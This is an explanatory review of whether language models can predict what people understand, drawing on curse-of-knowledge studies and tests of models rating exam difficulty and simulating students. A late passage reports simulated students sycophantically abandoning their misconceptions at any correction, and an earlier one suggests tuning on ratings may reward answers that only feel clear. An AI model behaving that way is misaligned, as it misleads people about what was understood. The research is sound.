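# Can language models judge whether people understand their explanations?

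## What it means to understand an explanation, and why experts misjudge it

People ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to explain tax rules, medical results, homework and computer code, usually because they know little about the subject. Models also grade explanations. A researcher or developer can give a model a text, ask how clear it is, and get a score within seconds, whereas testing human readers requires recruiting people, writing questions and spending money. The scores are useful only if they predict what human readers understand. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how well people who know something can judge what others know or will understand. Psychologists usually find that these people overestimate it, a tendency called the curse of knowledge.

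In an invented example, a patient who has never studied statistics tests positive for a disease that one person in 1,000 has. The test catches every case and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people. The patient asks a model how likely the disease is. The model answers that the prior odds are 1 to 999, the likelihood ratio is 20, the posterior odds are therefore 20 to 999, and the probability is about 2 per cent. Every step is right. The patient then asks the model to rate how clear this answer would be to a beginner, from 1 to 10. The model gives it a 9 and adds that the steps are in order and the arithmetic is complete.

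Whether the patient understood depends on what the patient has to be able to do. Researchers measure comprehension by what a reader can do after reading, such as answer questions, solve a new problem, or predict a result. Some measures are much more direct than others, and different measures can give different results for this text.

### Ways to measure whether an explanation works

The oldest method needs no reader at all. A readability formula turns counts of words, sentences and syllables into a score. The Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, which dates from 1975, estimates the American school grade that a reader needs:

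grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula's designers fitted its coefficients to people's scores on reading tests, so it in effect predicts comprehension from the length of words and sentences alone. Reversing the order of the sentences doesn't change the grade, and "prior odds" counts as two short words whether or not the patient understands them.

Rated clarity is the score that a person or a model gives a text for how clear it seems. A rater can notice problems that readability formulas miss, such as a missing definition or a badly chosen example. But the rating is still an impression. A statistician who rates an explanation meant for a patient is guessing whether the patient would understand it, and even a patient who rates it may believe they followed the argument only because it sounded confident.

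Reading time measures behaviour, so nobody has to give an opinion. Rudolf Flesch, whose name is on the best-known readability formulas, wrote in 1948 that data on how easily adults read would be a far better basis than children's test answers, but that no such data existed. Such data now exist. For *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 638 adults, 360 of them native speakers of English, as they read paragraphs from 30 Guardian articles. Language teachers had written a simpler version of each of the 162 paragraphs, and each participant saw one version or the other at random. The researchers recorded how long participants looked at each word, how many words they skipped and how often their eyes jumped back. With the simpler wording, native speakers read about 12 milliseconds a word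 faster and the other participants about 32.

Both versions of a paragraph have the same content, so the comparison isolates the effect of style. Gruteke Klein and colleagues tested how well 20 scoring methods account for the gain in reading ease. The methods included six traditional formulas, commercial systems from education, and prompted frontier language models, and all did poorly. Word length, word frequency and surprisal (how improbable a word is given the words before it) did better. So model ratings of readability are poor predictors of at least one aspect of how people read. The result doesn't show how well the same methods predict readers' answers to questions, which is what the traditional formulas were for. Reading time is also an imperfect measure of understanding. A reader can pass over "likelihood ratio" in a quarter of a second because they have given up on it, or spend ten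 seconds on it and work it out.

Comprehension questions come closer to what most people mean by understanding. In the eye-tracking study, each participant answered a multiple-choice question after every paragraph, without being able to go back to the text. But readers can often answer such questions by remembering words. For example, the patient can get full marks on a question about the probability of disease by answering "2 per cent", having learned only that number. Readers may also know the answer beforehand, so a careful study needs either a test before reading or a group that never sees the text.

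A transfer test asks for something the text did not contain. For example, if the disease instead affected one person in 100 and the test stayed the same, the answer would rise to about 17 per cent. A patient who followed the reasoning can work this out, or at least say that the number must go up, while one who memorised the result will probably say 2 per cent again. Transfer is a demanding standard and can underrate an explanation, because a patient may understand the idea but get the division wrong. Good transfer problems are also hard to write. If the new problem is too similar to the old one, readers can copy the steps, and if it is too different, nearly everybody fails, whichever explanation they read.

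Researchers can also plant an error and see who finds it. If the explanation gave the likelihood ratio as 200, a reader who had followed it would object, since 100 per cent divided by 5 per cent is 20. This test is sensible where people must supervise work they could not have done themselves, but it measures something narrower than understanding, because a careful reader may catch a wrong division without knowing what the ratio is for. A related property, checkability, is whether a given verifier accepts a model's correct solutions and rejects its incorrect ones, but a solution can pass that test without teaching a novice anything.

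The explanation given to the patient might well get a middling grade from a readability formula and a 9 from the model. The patient might read it quickly and answer the obvious question correctly, but fail to apply it to a new situation. These results wouldn't contradict each other, so anyone who claims that an explanation "works" needs to say by which measure.

### How a model becomes a judge

A model judge is a language model instructed to score text, usually without special training. The instruction describes the intended reader (for example, an adult who has never studied statistics), includes the text, and defines a scale, often with a sentence on what the lowest and highest scores mean. It may also require the judge to give reasons before the score. Other instructions have the judge pick the clearer of two explanations, or predict how many of 100 such readers will answer a given question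 correctly.

If the forecast is that 90 per cent of readers will understand an explanation, a researcher can count how many do and calculate how far off the forecast was. This isn't possible with a clarity score of 9 out of 10, because nobody has said what share of readers a 9 stands for. A researcher can only check whether readers better understand the explanations with higher scores.

In self-assessment, a model rates text that it wrote. This can happen in two ways, and researchers do not always specify which one they mean. If the patient asks for a rating in the same conversation, the model's input includes the question, the answer and perhaps pages of working that the patient never saw. If a researcher pastes the explanation into a new conversation, the model gets only the text. It is then in much the same position as another model acting as judge, except that it has the same training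 as the model that wrote the explanation, so it can interpret any undefined term just as easily. A judge from another developer has different training, but both models will have learned from much of the same public text, and both can interpret statistical terms that a beginner could not.

### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a model forecasts how many readers will understand each of five explanations, and researchers then test readers on all five.

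| Explanation | Predicted share | Measured share | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 90% | 60% | 2 | 3 |
| C | 85% | 75% | 3 | 1 |
| D | 80% | 40% | 4 | 5 |
| E | 75% | 55% | 5 | 4 |

Predicted comprehension averages 85 per cent and measured comprehension averages 60 per cent. The model's bias is the first average minus the second, or +25 percentage points. A positive bias means the model is overconfident.

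Discrimination is how well the predictions put the explanations in order, from least to most understood. The usual statistic is a rank correlation, which compares two orderings and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). For Spearman's version, called rho, take the difference d between the two ranks of each explanation, square the differences and add them up. With n explanations and no ties,

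rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here the differences are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 8, and rho is 1 − 48/120, or 0.6. Kendall's tau is based on pairs instead. The model puts 7 of the 10 pairs in the right order and 3 in the wrong order, so tau is (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4. The two figures differ even though they describe the same ordering, so a rho from one study cannot be compared directly with a tau from another.

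So this model is badly overconfident but still ranks fairly well. Subtracting 25 from every forecast would remove the bias but not the ranking errors. Rho would stay at 0.6, and the model would still place C third when it should be first. A judge who always answers "60 per cent" has no bias but can't help anyone choose between explanations. Small samples also deserve some suspicion, because a random ordering of five items reaches a rho of 0.6 or better about one time in six.

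### The curse of knowledge in people

The best-known demonstration is from 1990, when Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford University, had one group of people tap out well-known songs while another group tried to name them. *Music Monday Can You Name That Tune Most Likely Not* (2019), a blog post on the experiment, reports that the tappers chose from a list of 25 songs and tapped 120 times in all, and that the listeners named 3 correctly, or 2.5 per cent. The tappers had predicted 50 per cent, a bias of 47.5 points, which is larger than almost any other in this literature. The usual explanation is that tappers hear the melody in their heads along with the taps, while listeners hear only knocking. Tapping is an extreme case because it removes pitch altogether, whereas ordinary prose loses much less of what the writer means. We also cannot tell from these averages whether the tappers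 knew which songs were easier to recognise.

A year earlier Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, had put the idea into mathematics and tested it with money at stake. Let X be some quantity, such as a company's profit. Let I₀ be what a less informed person knows and I₁ what a better informed person knows, where I₁ contains everything in I₀ and more. Write E(X|I₀) for the best forecast of X from I₀. The informed person's task is to forecast the uninformed person's forecast. Probability theory has a rule for this, the law of iterated expectations, under which the extra information should simply drop out. Camerer and colleagues let it leak in:

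E[E(X|I₀)|I₁] = w × E(X|I₁) + (1 − w) × E(X|I₀)

The weight w measures the strength of the curse. It is 0 when the informed person ignores the extra knowledge, as the rule requires, and 1 when they act as if everybody shared it. If uninformed people forecast a profit of $3, the true profit is $4, and an informed person guesses that the uninformed forecast was $3.50, then w is 0.5. The same arithmetic applies to comprehension if we assume that a reader who knows everything the writer knows would succeed 100 per cent of the time. The model in the table then has a w of 25/40, or about 0.63, and Newton's tappers have a w of about 0.49, assuming they would always recognise their own song.

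In the experiment, 51 students at the Wharton business school read short investment reports from 1980 on eight real companies and predicted each company's earnings per share for that year. Other people then saw the same reports with the true 1980 earnings added, and guessed the first group's average prediction. Some guessed alone and earned a dollar for each guess within 10 per cent. Others, in groups of nine, traded assets that paid out the first group's average prediction, so anyone who priced an asset by the true earnings stood to lose money.

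The informed guesses were biased towards the true earnings, which the first group had never seen. Camerer and colleagues also ran a control in which 31 students who did not see the true earnings guessed the first group's average with no systematic error. The bias therefore came from the extra knowledge, not from the difficulty of the task.

Diamond Shamrock's earnings show how this might happen. The company earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned in passing that an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would matter less in the coming year. To someone who has seen the $3.66, that remark looks like the most important one on the page, and it seems that every reader must have used it, but someone who hasn't seen the figure reads it as one remark among many. Camerer and colleagues offer this as an illustration and did not test it, but it also describes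 well what goes wrong with the patient's explanation, where "The likelihood ratio is 20" looks sufficient to anyone who already knows what it implies.

Pamela Hinds's 1999 paper on the "curse of expertise" examined the same question for practical skills. Participants predicted how long a beginner would need to learn simple operations on a mobile phone, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. Their predictions were too short. According to a summary by OpenSesame, a company that sells online training, participants with more expertise underestimated the time by more. This adds to the song and earnings studies by showing that experts misjudge how much work learning takes, as well as who already knows what.

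In all of these studies, the predictors knew more than the people whose answers they predicted. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly, psychologists at the University of Chicago, studied people who were themselves trying to get a meaning across. In each of 40 pairs, the speaker read ambiguous sentences aloud, with one meaning in mind for each. The listener said which meaning they took from the sentence, and the speaker guessed whether the listener had understood it as intended. Twelve of the sentences had ambiguous grammar, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", and four contained a word with two meanings. The speakers knew beforehand that the sentences were ambiguous, but thought their intonation would make the intended meaning clear.

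Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, a report from the university's news office, gives three figures: listeners misunderstood 39 per cent of the time, speakers who thought they had been understood were wrong in 46 per cent of cases, and speakers wrongly thought they had failed in 12 per cent. These figures are inconsistent if taken literally, because 46 per cent of the sentences speakers thought had succeeded would have failed, as would 88 per cent of the rest, so the overall failure rate could not be as low as 39 per cent. The numbers fit together if 46 per cent is the share of misunderstood sentences that speakers thought had been understood, and 12 per cent is the share of understood sentences that they thought had not. On that reading, speakers expected to succeed about 72 per cent of the time and succeeded 61 per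 cent of the time, a bias of about 11 points. They also had some sense of which sentences had worked, since they expected success for 88 per cent of the understood sentences and 46 per cent of the others. This is a much milder error than being "wrong nearly half the time", and it matches the pattern in the table, where estimates are too high overall but partly correct in their order.

Keysar and Henly's second experiment tested outside judges rather than speakers assessing themselves. Observers who knew what the speaker meant listened to recordings and guessed what the listener had understood. They did not systematically overestimate the listener's understanding. Keysar's explanation is that the mental effort of speaking makes it hard for speakers to notice that their words are difficult for others. This doesn't fit well with the earnings experiment, where the informed participants had written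 nothing but were still biased. Knowledge and authorship probably both contribute to the bias, to degrees that vary by task. An observer can hear flat intonation in a recording, but someone who already has the answer when reading an investment report has no comparable evidence of how the report reads without it.

### What learning does to the ranking

Most of this research is about bias. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, also measured discrimination (they call bias "calibration" and discrimination "resolution"). In their first experiment, 131 students went through 40 trivia questions three times. After answering each question, they learned the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without having studied. A separate group of 100 students answered the questions to establish their true difficulty,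 which ranged from 2 to 89 per cent correct.

As the students learned the answers, both kinds of accuracy got worse. In Tullis and Feder's linear fit, the overestimate rose from about 9 points in the first round to about 12 in the third. The Pearson correlation between estimates and true difficulty, both measured as percentages, fell from about 0.54 to 0.49. These changes are modest, but the students gained only a little expertise from three rounds of trivia.

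In one of two further experiments, only half the students learned the right answers. That half overestimated by about 6 points at first and 10 by the end, while the other students had almost no bias. Yet the students who learned the answers were better at telling hard questions from easy ones, with a correlation about 0.1 higher. In the other experiment, students did not have to attempt the questions first, and seeing the answer again raised their estimates and improved their ranking of the questions by difficulty. Knowing the answer can therefore make a judge both more overconfident and better at ranking. Ranking got worse over the rounds only when people had to attempt each question before estimating.

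Tullis and Feder's explanation is that students lose clues about difficulty as they learn. A student who fails a question, or takes a long time to recall the answer, learns something about how hard it is for others. By the third round, students recall nearly every answer quickly, so success and speed no longer separate hard questions from easy ones. The students relied on their own experience less as it became less informative, and when the researchers deliberately reduced that reliance, the estimates did not improve, because the students had nothing better to base them on. These findings count against the older theory that people rely too heavily on their own experience and fail to suppress it.

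### Which corrections worked

Most of the obvious remedies fail. Camerer and colleagues paid people for accuracy and told some of them the right figure after every guess. The 13 people who got this feedback did no better than the 19 who were only paid, though a slight benefit could have gone unnoticed in groups this small. According to Tullis and Feder, explicitly warning people about the curse of knowledge and telling them to concentrate on the other person's perspective also failed, as did rewards and penalties in a study of accounting decisions. Hinds tried to make predictors think about what might hold a beginner up, but this did little to improve the experts' predictions.

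Trading in a market cut the bias to about half what it was among people who guessed alone, though the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Camerer and colleagues attributed the reduction to the less biased traders, who seemed to know they were less biased and made slightly more than their share of the bids and offers. If that is right, the market worked more by giving better judges greater influence than by improving anyone's judgement.

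*Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005) found in five experiments that people overrate how well they convey tone in writing. According to the British Psychological Society, participants who first read their sarcastic message aloud in a neutral voice judged more accurately how likely the recipient was to miss the sarcasm. People who watched a video of a joke being performed before they emailed it were more likely to overrate how funny the recipient would find it. Tullis and Feder note that people predict others' knowledge markedly better when they have valid information about those particular people's experiences.

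Nearly all the methods that failed had the expert try harder with the same information. Reading a message aloud in a flat voice helps because the writer hears something closer to what the recipient will get, and information about the actual reader directly provides what the writer was missing. For the statistics explanation, the equivalent would be watching one patient attempt the new problem.

### Readers misjudge themselves too

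Novices are also unreliable judges of their own understanding. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this problem the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks, write out step by step how a device works, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. People had mistaken familiarity with a device for knowledge of how it works, and they found out only when they had to explain it.

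Listeners in Keysar and Henly's study had the same trouble with single sentences. Schonwlad reports that they were just as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood. If confidence is the same either way, we can't tell from a reader's "yes, that was clear" whether they got the point.

People seem to overestimate their understanding more when the material sounds familiar. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, a 2026 study, native Italian speakers overestimated how much they understood of what a speaker meant more when listening to Spanish than to Northern Jiangsu Chinese. Native Mandarin speakers showed the opposite pattern. Listeners were more confident with the language closer to their own, and this extra confidence accounted for the extra overestimation. Listening to foreign speech is quite different from reading English prose, but an explanation in smooth, friendly,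 everyday words could likewise raise readers' sense of having understood by more than it raises their understanding.

Human ratings of clarity are therefore an imperfect standard for judging model ratings. When the two agree, both may reflect how well readers understand an explanation or just how pleasant it is to read. Only a test of what readers can do after reading it can distinguish these possibilities.

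### Whether the curse should carry over to models

We can ask whether a model's predictions show the curse of knowledge without settling whether the model knows anything in the human sense, because the curse is a pattern in predictions. There are decent reasons to expect either answer.

Tullis and Feder's account suggests that language models will have trouble judging what people understand, especially when ranking questions by difficulty. A student who has been through the questions three times learns little about their difficulty from answering correctly, because they get nearly all of them right. A strong model starts in that position on most topics novices ask about. It can answer easy and hard questions correctly at about the same speed, so its own performance gives few clues about which ones a beginner would get wrong. In a chat, it also has little evidence about the particular reader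 beyond the few lines that person typed.

Self-assessment within the same conversation adds another problem because the model's input includes its full working when it produces the rating, much as the traders had the 1980 earnings on the page in front of them. Training may also contribute. Models learn from text that experts wrote, which includes the experts' misjudgements, and developers tune chat models partly on people's ratings of answers, which would reward answers that make people feel they have understood.

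However, some causes of human misjudgment have no obvious counterpart in language models. People who know a melody can't set that knowledge aside, but a researcher can open a new conversation and give the model only the explanation, without the working that led to it. The model is then in roughly the same position as Keysar and Henly's observers, who did not systematically overestimate how well listeners understood. The comparison is limited because the model still has everything it learned in training.

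Models' training data also includes an enormous number of examples of people failing to understand things, such as questions on forums, corrected wrong answers and teachers' notes on common mistakes. An experienced teacher can draw on a few thousand pupils at most. These examples give clues about novices in general, which the trivia students lacked. Testing how well models estimate exam difficulty is one way to find out whether a model prompted to act as a judge uses them.

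If models are biased, their bias may be easier to correct than people's. A researcher who has tested real readers on a few dozen explanations can work out that a model with a given prompt overestimates their understanding by, say, 25 points, and subtract that from its later estimates. The correction should hold as long as the model, the prompt and the kind of reader stay the same, but it won't help if the model ranks the explanations in the wrong order.

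## Tests of whether models know what people find hard

To tell where an explanation will lose readers, a writer has to know what they find hard. Someone who writes "the likelihood ratio is 20" for a patient, for example, has to notice that many patients will stop following at that point. So before asking whether a model's clarity scores mean anything, it helps to run a simpler test of whether the model can tell how hard a question was for the many people who have already tried to answer it.

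Exam questions are good material for testing whether models know what people find hard, because examiners try them out on hundreds or thousands of students and count how many get each one right. These tests are an imperfect guide to whether a model can judge explanations, since it might detect that a tempting wrong option makes a question hard but overlook that a missing definition makes a paragraph hard, or the reverse. Still, a model that can't predict which questions beginners get wrong would be a questionable choice for judging which paragraphs they won't understand.

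### Rating a question and sitting the test

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested 21 models on four sets of exam questions. One set has 667 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), each answered by more than 300 medical students. Another has 793 questions on English reading passages from Cambridge's language tests. The other two come from the SAT, the American college admission test, with 1,338 questions on reading and writing and 1,385 on mathematics. The SAT questions are labelled only "easy", "medium" or "hard", while the USMLE and Cambridge questions each have a numerical difficulty score.

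Each model did two jobs. As an observer, it saw the question with the correct answer and estimated its difficulty. As a test-taker, it had to find the answer itself.

Turning the test-taker results into difficulties takes some statistics. Li and colleagues treated the 21 models as a class of 21 students and fitted the Rasch model, the simplest member of item response theory, a family of methods that examiners use to put questions and students on one scale. Each test-taker m has an ability θ, each question i has a difficulty β, and

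P(m answers i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₘ − βᵢ))

The chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73 per cent, and if ability is two units lower, it is 12 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable.

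The procedure needs some wrong answers to estimate how hard a question is. When nearly every test-taker gets a question right, the table shows that the question is easy for them but gives almost no information about how easy. This is a serious problem when the test-takers are all strong models.

### Weak rankings from strong models

As observers, the models ranked the questions poorly. The table gives Spearman's rho between a model's ratings and the difficulty for real test-takers.

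| Exam | Average of 21 models | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge reading | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

On average, GPT-4.1 judged what people find hard better than GPT-5 did, although GPT-5 is stronger at nearly everything else. GPT-5 ranked the medical questions better than any other model, but it ranked the maths questions worse than GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model that reached 0.40. The weakest models did worse still, with Llama 2 7B averaging 0.04, so some ability clearly helps, but from around the middle of the range, more ability doesn't reliably improve the rankings.

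The stronger models' ratings also clustered at the easy end of the scale, which is the overconfidence that the curse of knowledge would predict. The models' ratings correlated more with one another than with the students' results, especially among the more capable models, which limits the benefit of combining several models' ratings. On SAT mathematics, averaging the ratings of the 14 best models raised the correlation with students' results from 0.56 to 0.66 because some of the errors cancelled out, but on the USMLE adding more models soon made the ranking worse.

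The test-taker results show little resemblance between what is hard for models and what is hard for people. Li and colleagues took the third of questions that people found hardest and calculated the share that more than 90 per cent of the models answered correctly, which they call the "savant rate". It was 70.4 per cent on the USMLE and between 22 and 32 per cent on the other three exams. Hardly any questions were easy for people but answered wrongly by most models.

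Difficulty computed from the models' right and wrong answers seems to be about as good a guide to human difficulty as a typical model's ratings. Its correlations with human difficulty on the four exams (0.13, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.39) average 0.28, the same as the average for the ratings. Li and colleagues conclude that it is an even worse guide than the ratings, which is true when it is compared with the better observers, such as GPT-4.1, but not with the average.

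The models' ratings had little to do with their own errors, though. When a question that a model got wrong was paired with one it got right, the model had rated the first as harder only 56 per cent of the time on average, when guessing would give 50. GPT-5's figure was 67 per cent. Like the trivia players in Tullis and Feder's experiments once they had learned the answers, most of these models make too few errors to learn much from them about what others find hard, and their ratings make little use of the errors they do make.

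A correlation of 0.44 is not high, but the trivia players' own estimates reached only about 0.5, so people aren't very good at this either. Because the tasks and statistics differ, we can't conclude much from the gap between the two figures.

### Bias is the easier half to fix

Much of what later studies found makes more sense when bias and discrimination are kept apart. In the follow-up study *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), a team that overlaps with Li's, had newer models label reading and writing questions as easy, medium or hard. On 217 test questions, GPT-5 labelled none of the hard ones as hard. It labelled all of the easy questions as easy, along with 89 per cent of the medium ones and 57 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-5.4, a later model, correctly labelled about 5 per cent of the hard questions, while GPT-4.1 correctly labelled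 43 per cent.

GPT-5's answers are close to useless as difficulty labels but fair as a ranking. When it did call a question "medium", the question was usually one of the hard ones, and its answers had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the true levels, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4.1. GPT-5's labels got worse when it reasoned more before answering. Their agreement with the true levels fell from 0.41 with minimal reasoning to 0.20 at the default setting, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One possible reason is that a model rates a question as easier after working through it carefully, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

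The same split appears in Brazil's national school-leaving exam, the ENEM. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, had ten models rate the difficulty of 1,031 of its questions from 1 to 10. Every model underestimated the difficulty, most by about 1 point and OpenAI's o3 by about 3. The best rank correlation was 0.37. Always answering with the average difficulty gave a smaller typical error than any model, but it cannot rank the questions. Since each model's underestimate was nearly the same across questions, adding a constant to its ratings removes much of the error.

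Two smaller findings from Brant and colleagues matter for explanations. In mathematics, students did better on questions with diagrams or tables than on those without, but the models, which received the visuals as text descriptions, rated the two kinds about equally hard. When the team named a country in the prompt to suggest a different population of students, the ratings shifted only slightly and inconsistently, which suggests that the models were estimating difficulty for something like a generic student.

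*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) reports the best direct ratings of medical questions mentioned so far. Claude Opus 5 reached 0.44 on 201 of Li's USMLE questions and 0.49 on 158 questions from the certifying exam for American physician assistants. GPT-5 had 0.36 on Li's full USMLE set. With so few questions, the 0.44 could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction, so it is only weak evidence of progress.

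Xiong and colleagues' more useful result is about how to ask models which questions people find hard. They gave six open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) pairs of questions and asked which one would be harder for the people taking the exam. Each question appeared in at least 40 pairs, and the language model saw each pair in both orders, because some models favour whichever option comes first. They then used the Bradley–Terry model to turn these choices into a difficulty score for each question. It has the same form as the Rasch model, with a second question in place of the test-taker. The wider the gap between two questions' scores, the more likely the higher-scoring one is to be chosen as harder.

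Comparing questions in pairs produced a better ranking than asking the same model to rate difficulty from 0 to 100 in 11 of 12 cases (six models on two exams). The best of the six, Gemma 4 31B, improved from 0.35 to 0.42 on the USMLE. It picked the harder question only about 64 per cent of the time, but combining many such weak judgements made the ranking more accurate, and 10 to 15 comparisons per question gave most models nearly all of the benefit. Comparing two questions doesn't require the model to estimate how good the students are, which is apparently what models get most wrong. However, the weakest model still ranked questions poorly even with the extra comparisons.

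### Playing the student

A model could act as a struggling student instead of estimating difficulty directly. Li and colleagues tried this by briefly instructing models to play a weak, average or strong student. The models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 playing a weak student still got 91 per cent of the SAT maths questions right, against 92 per cent without the role.

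The roles did help with ratings. Averaging a model's predictions over the different roles raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues think this gain came only from noise cancelling out, not from successful simulation. The follow-up by Wang and colleagues suggests that noise cancelling out doesn't fully explain GPT-5's gain. On the SAT reading and writing questions, the weak-student role alone raised its correlation from 0.38 to 0.50, and it began to label some of the hard questions as hard. Telling the model to think about weaker students seems to have shifted its difficulty ratings, which left more room to tell questions apart.

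Simulating whole classrooms gave much better results. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, used 631 maths questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US government test given to a representative sample of pupils. They had a model answer each question 300 times, each time as a pupil with a given skill level: 75 "below basic", 105 "basic", 75 "proficient" and 45 "advanced". The share of simulated pupils who answered correctly was the predicted success rate. With three Gemma models combined, the predictions correlated with the real success rates at 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12.

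When Acquaye and colleagues asked models directly what percentage of pupils would succeed, the correlations were close to zero, and GPT-4o did no better than 0.15. In Li's results, however, GPT-4o reached 0.55 on SAT mathematics. The model is the same, so the difference must come from the questions, the pupils or the wording of the request. A good correlation on one exam doesn't establish that a model can rate difficulty in general. The failure of direct questioning also makes it less of a worry that the models had memorised the published success rates, because asking for the percentages should then have worked.

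The models that were worse at maths generally simulated classrooms better. Gemma 2 9B solves 72 per cent of the questions on its own, and its simulated classrooms scored 0.61 to 0.74. Llama 3.3 70B solves 92 per cent and simulated pupils relatively poorly. Acquaye and colleagues suggest that a model can imitate someone who finds a question difficult only if the model finds it difficult too, which fits the savant rates. But model family seems to matter at least as much as maths ability. Llama 3 8B solves 81 per cent of the questions and its classrooms scored only 0.42 to 0.44, while Gemma 3 27B solves 83 per cent and its classrooms scored above 0.70.

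*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, November 2026) points the other way. It examined conversations in which teachers practised on simulated primary-school pupils, each with a written profile listing what the child knew and which mistakes to keep making. In 130 conversations with at least one violation of the profile, the most common violation was knowing too much. In the subtraction scenario, 67 per cent of violations were cases of the pupil showing knowledge or methods that the profile ruled out. When the team replayed such moments with five model configurations, the more capable models generally repeated the violation less often. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce repeat violations, and it slightly increased them when the model also had to keep up a conversation.

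The two findings may be compatible, because they concern different tasks. A classroom simulation needs simulated students who fail the questions that real students fail, and a model's own mistakes supply some of those failures. A teacher's practice pupil must keep one particular misconception while someone argues against it, which requires following an instruction closely, and stronger models are better at that. GPT-5.3-chat, the model used for the original subtraction pupils, broke the profile in 62 per cent of the replays when it saw only the teacher's question and in 90 per cent when its instructions included the earlier conversation. Testing a simulated student with single questions therefore makes it look better at keeping to its profile than it is.

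*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) reports that a simulated student drops its misconception at almost any sign of correction and recomputes the answer from what the model knows. Real pupils are much more stubborn. A writer who tested an explanation on a simulated student would conclude that the explanation had cleared up the confusion, even though any reply might have had the same effect.

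Even the good simulated classrooms often made different mistakes from real ones. Acquaye and colleagues checked whether the most popular wrong answer among simulated pupils was also the most popular among real ones. The two matched on only 31 to 47 per cent of questions, while picking at random would match on 20 to 25 per cent. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in programming, where the simulated code resembled real students' code least on the problems that students struggled with most. This may not matter to someone setting an exam, who mainly needs to know how many will fail. But the simulations are weakest at predicting what readers will wrongly believe after reading an explanation, which is what someone trying to repair it needs to know.

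Data from real students helps a lot. Wang and colleagues trained ConvBERT, a small language model, on questions with known difficulty, and it reached 0.63 on the test questions, slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 and well ahead of GPT-5.4's 0.40. In *Synthetic Student Responses* (2026), a language model describes each question's features, and a neural network trained on real students' answers uses those features to predict who will get it right. On questions the network had never seen, the resulting difficulties had a rank correlation of about 0.76 with the true ones, which is about as accurate as an estimate from 5,800 real answers to those questions. *StudentSim* (2026) trains each simulator on the records of one learner. The text of a question therefore carries a good deal of information about its difficulty, and a language model can help extract it, but a model that is simply asked how hard a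 question is has no data on how students did.

### Knowing a reader's limits and writing within them

Even if a model knows what the reader doesn't know, it still has to write accordingly. An October 2026 study of role-play separates these two abilities more cleanly than any exam can.

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote 480 scenes in which a character can't perceive some fact in the model's prompt. In one, two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. The character overhears them but knows no Spanish, and a companion asks what they said. Each scene has a twin that is identical except for the object and place in the hidden fact. Zhang's score is the share of replies that mention the scene's own fact minus the share that mention the twin's. This subtraction cancels out lucky guesses, so a model that keeps to what the character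 knows scores zero.

The leak averaged 67 points across eleven open-weight models when the character couldn't understand the language and 72 when the character couldn't hear the speech. Zhang also asked the models, in separate conversations, whether the character could hear and understand what the others had said. For the language scenes, ten of the eleven models answered correctly at least 87 per cent of the time. The leak was just as large (68 points) when counting only the scenes where a model answered correctly. One character complained of not understanding a word and then mentioned the envelope and the parking lot.

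This can happen because a correct belief about someone does not necessarily control everything one writes for them. A model needs only one inference to state that the character knows no Spanish. To write as the character, it must apply that inference at every word, even though the prompt contains the hidden fact and that fact is the obvious answer to the companion's question. Zhang suggests that fiction may be partly responsible, because novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and report what the characters failed to notice. A model that continues a scene from that omniscient viewpoint will leak the hidden fact. Consistent with this, models that wrote the character's line as the scene's author leaked nearly as much as models that played the character. The informed participants in the earnings experiment made much the same mistake.

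Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked, so the failure isn't inevitable. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 scored at most 1 point, Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9. In about 99 per cent of control scenes, these models still used the facts that the character was allowed to know, so they weren't avoiding leaks by being evasive. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 26 points when the prompt listed only the character's languages, but more reasoning effort cut that to 3.

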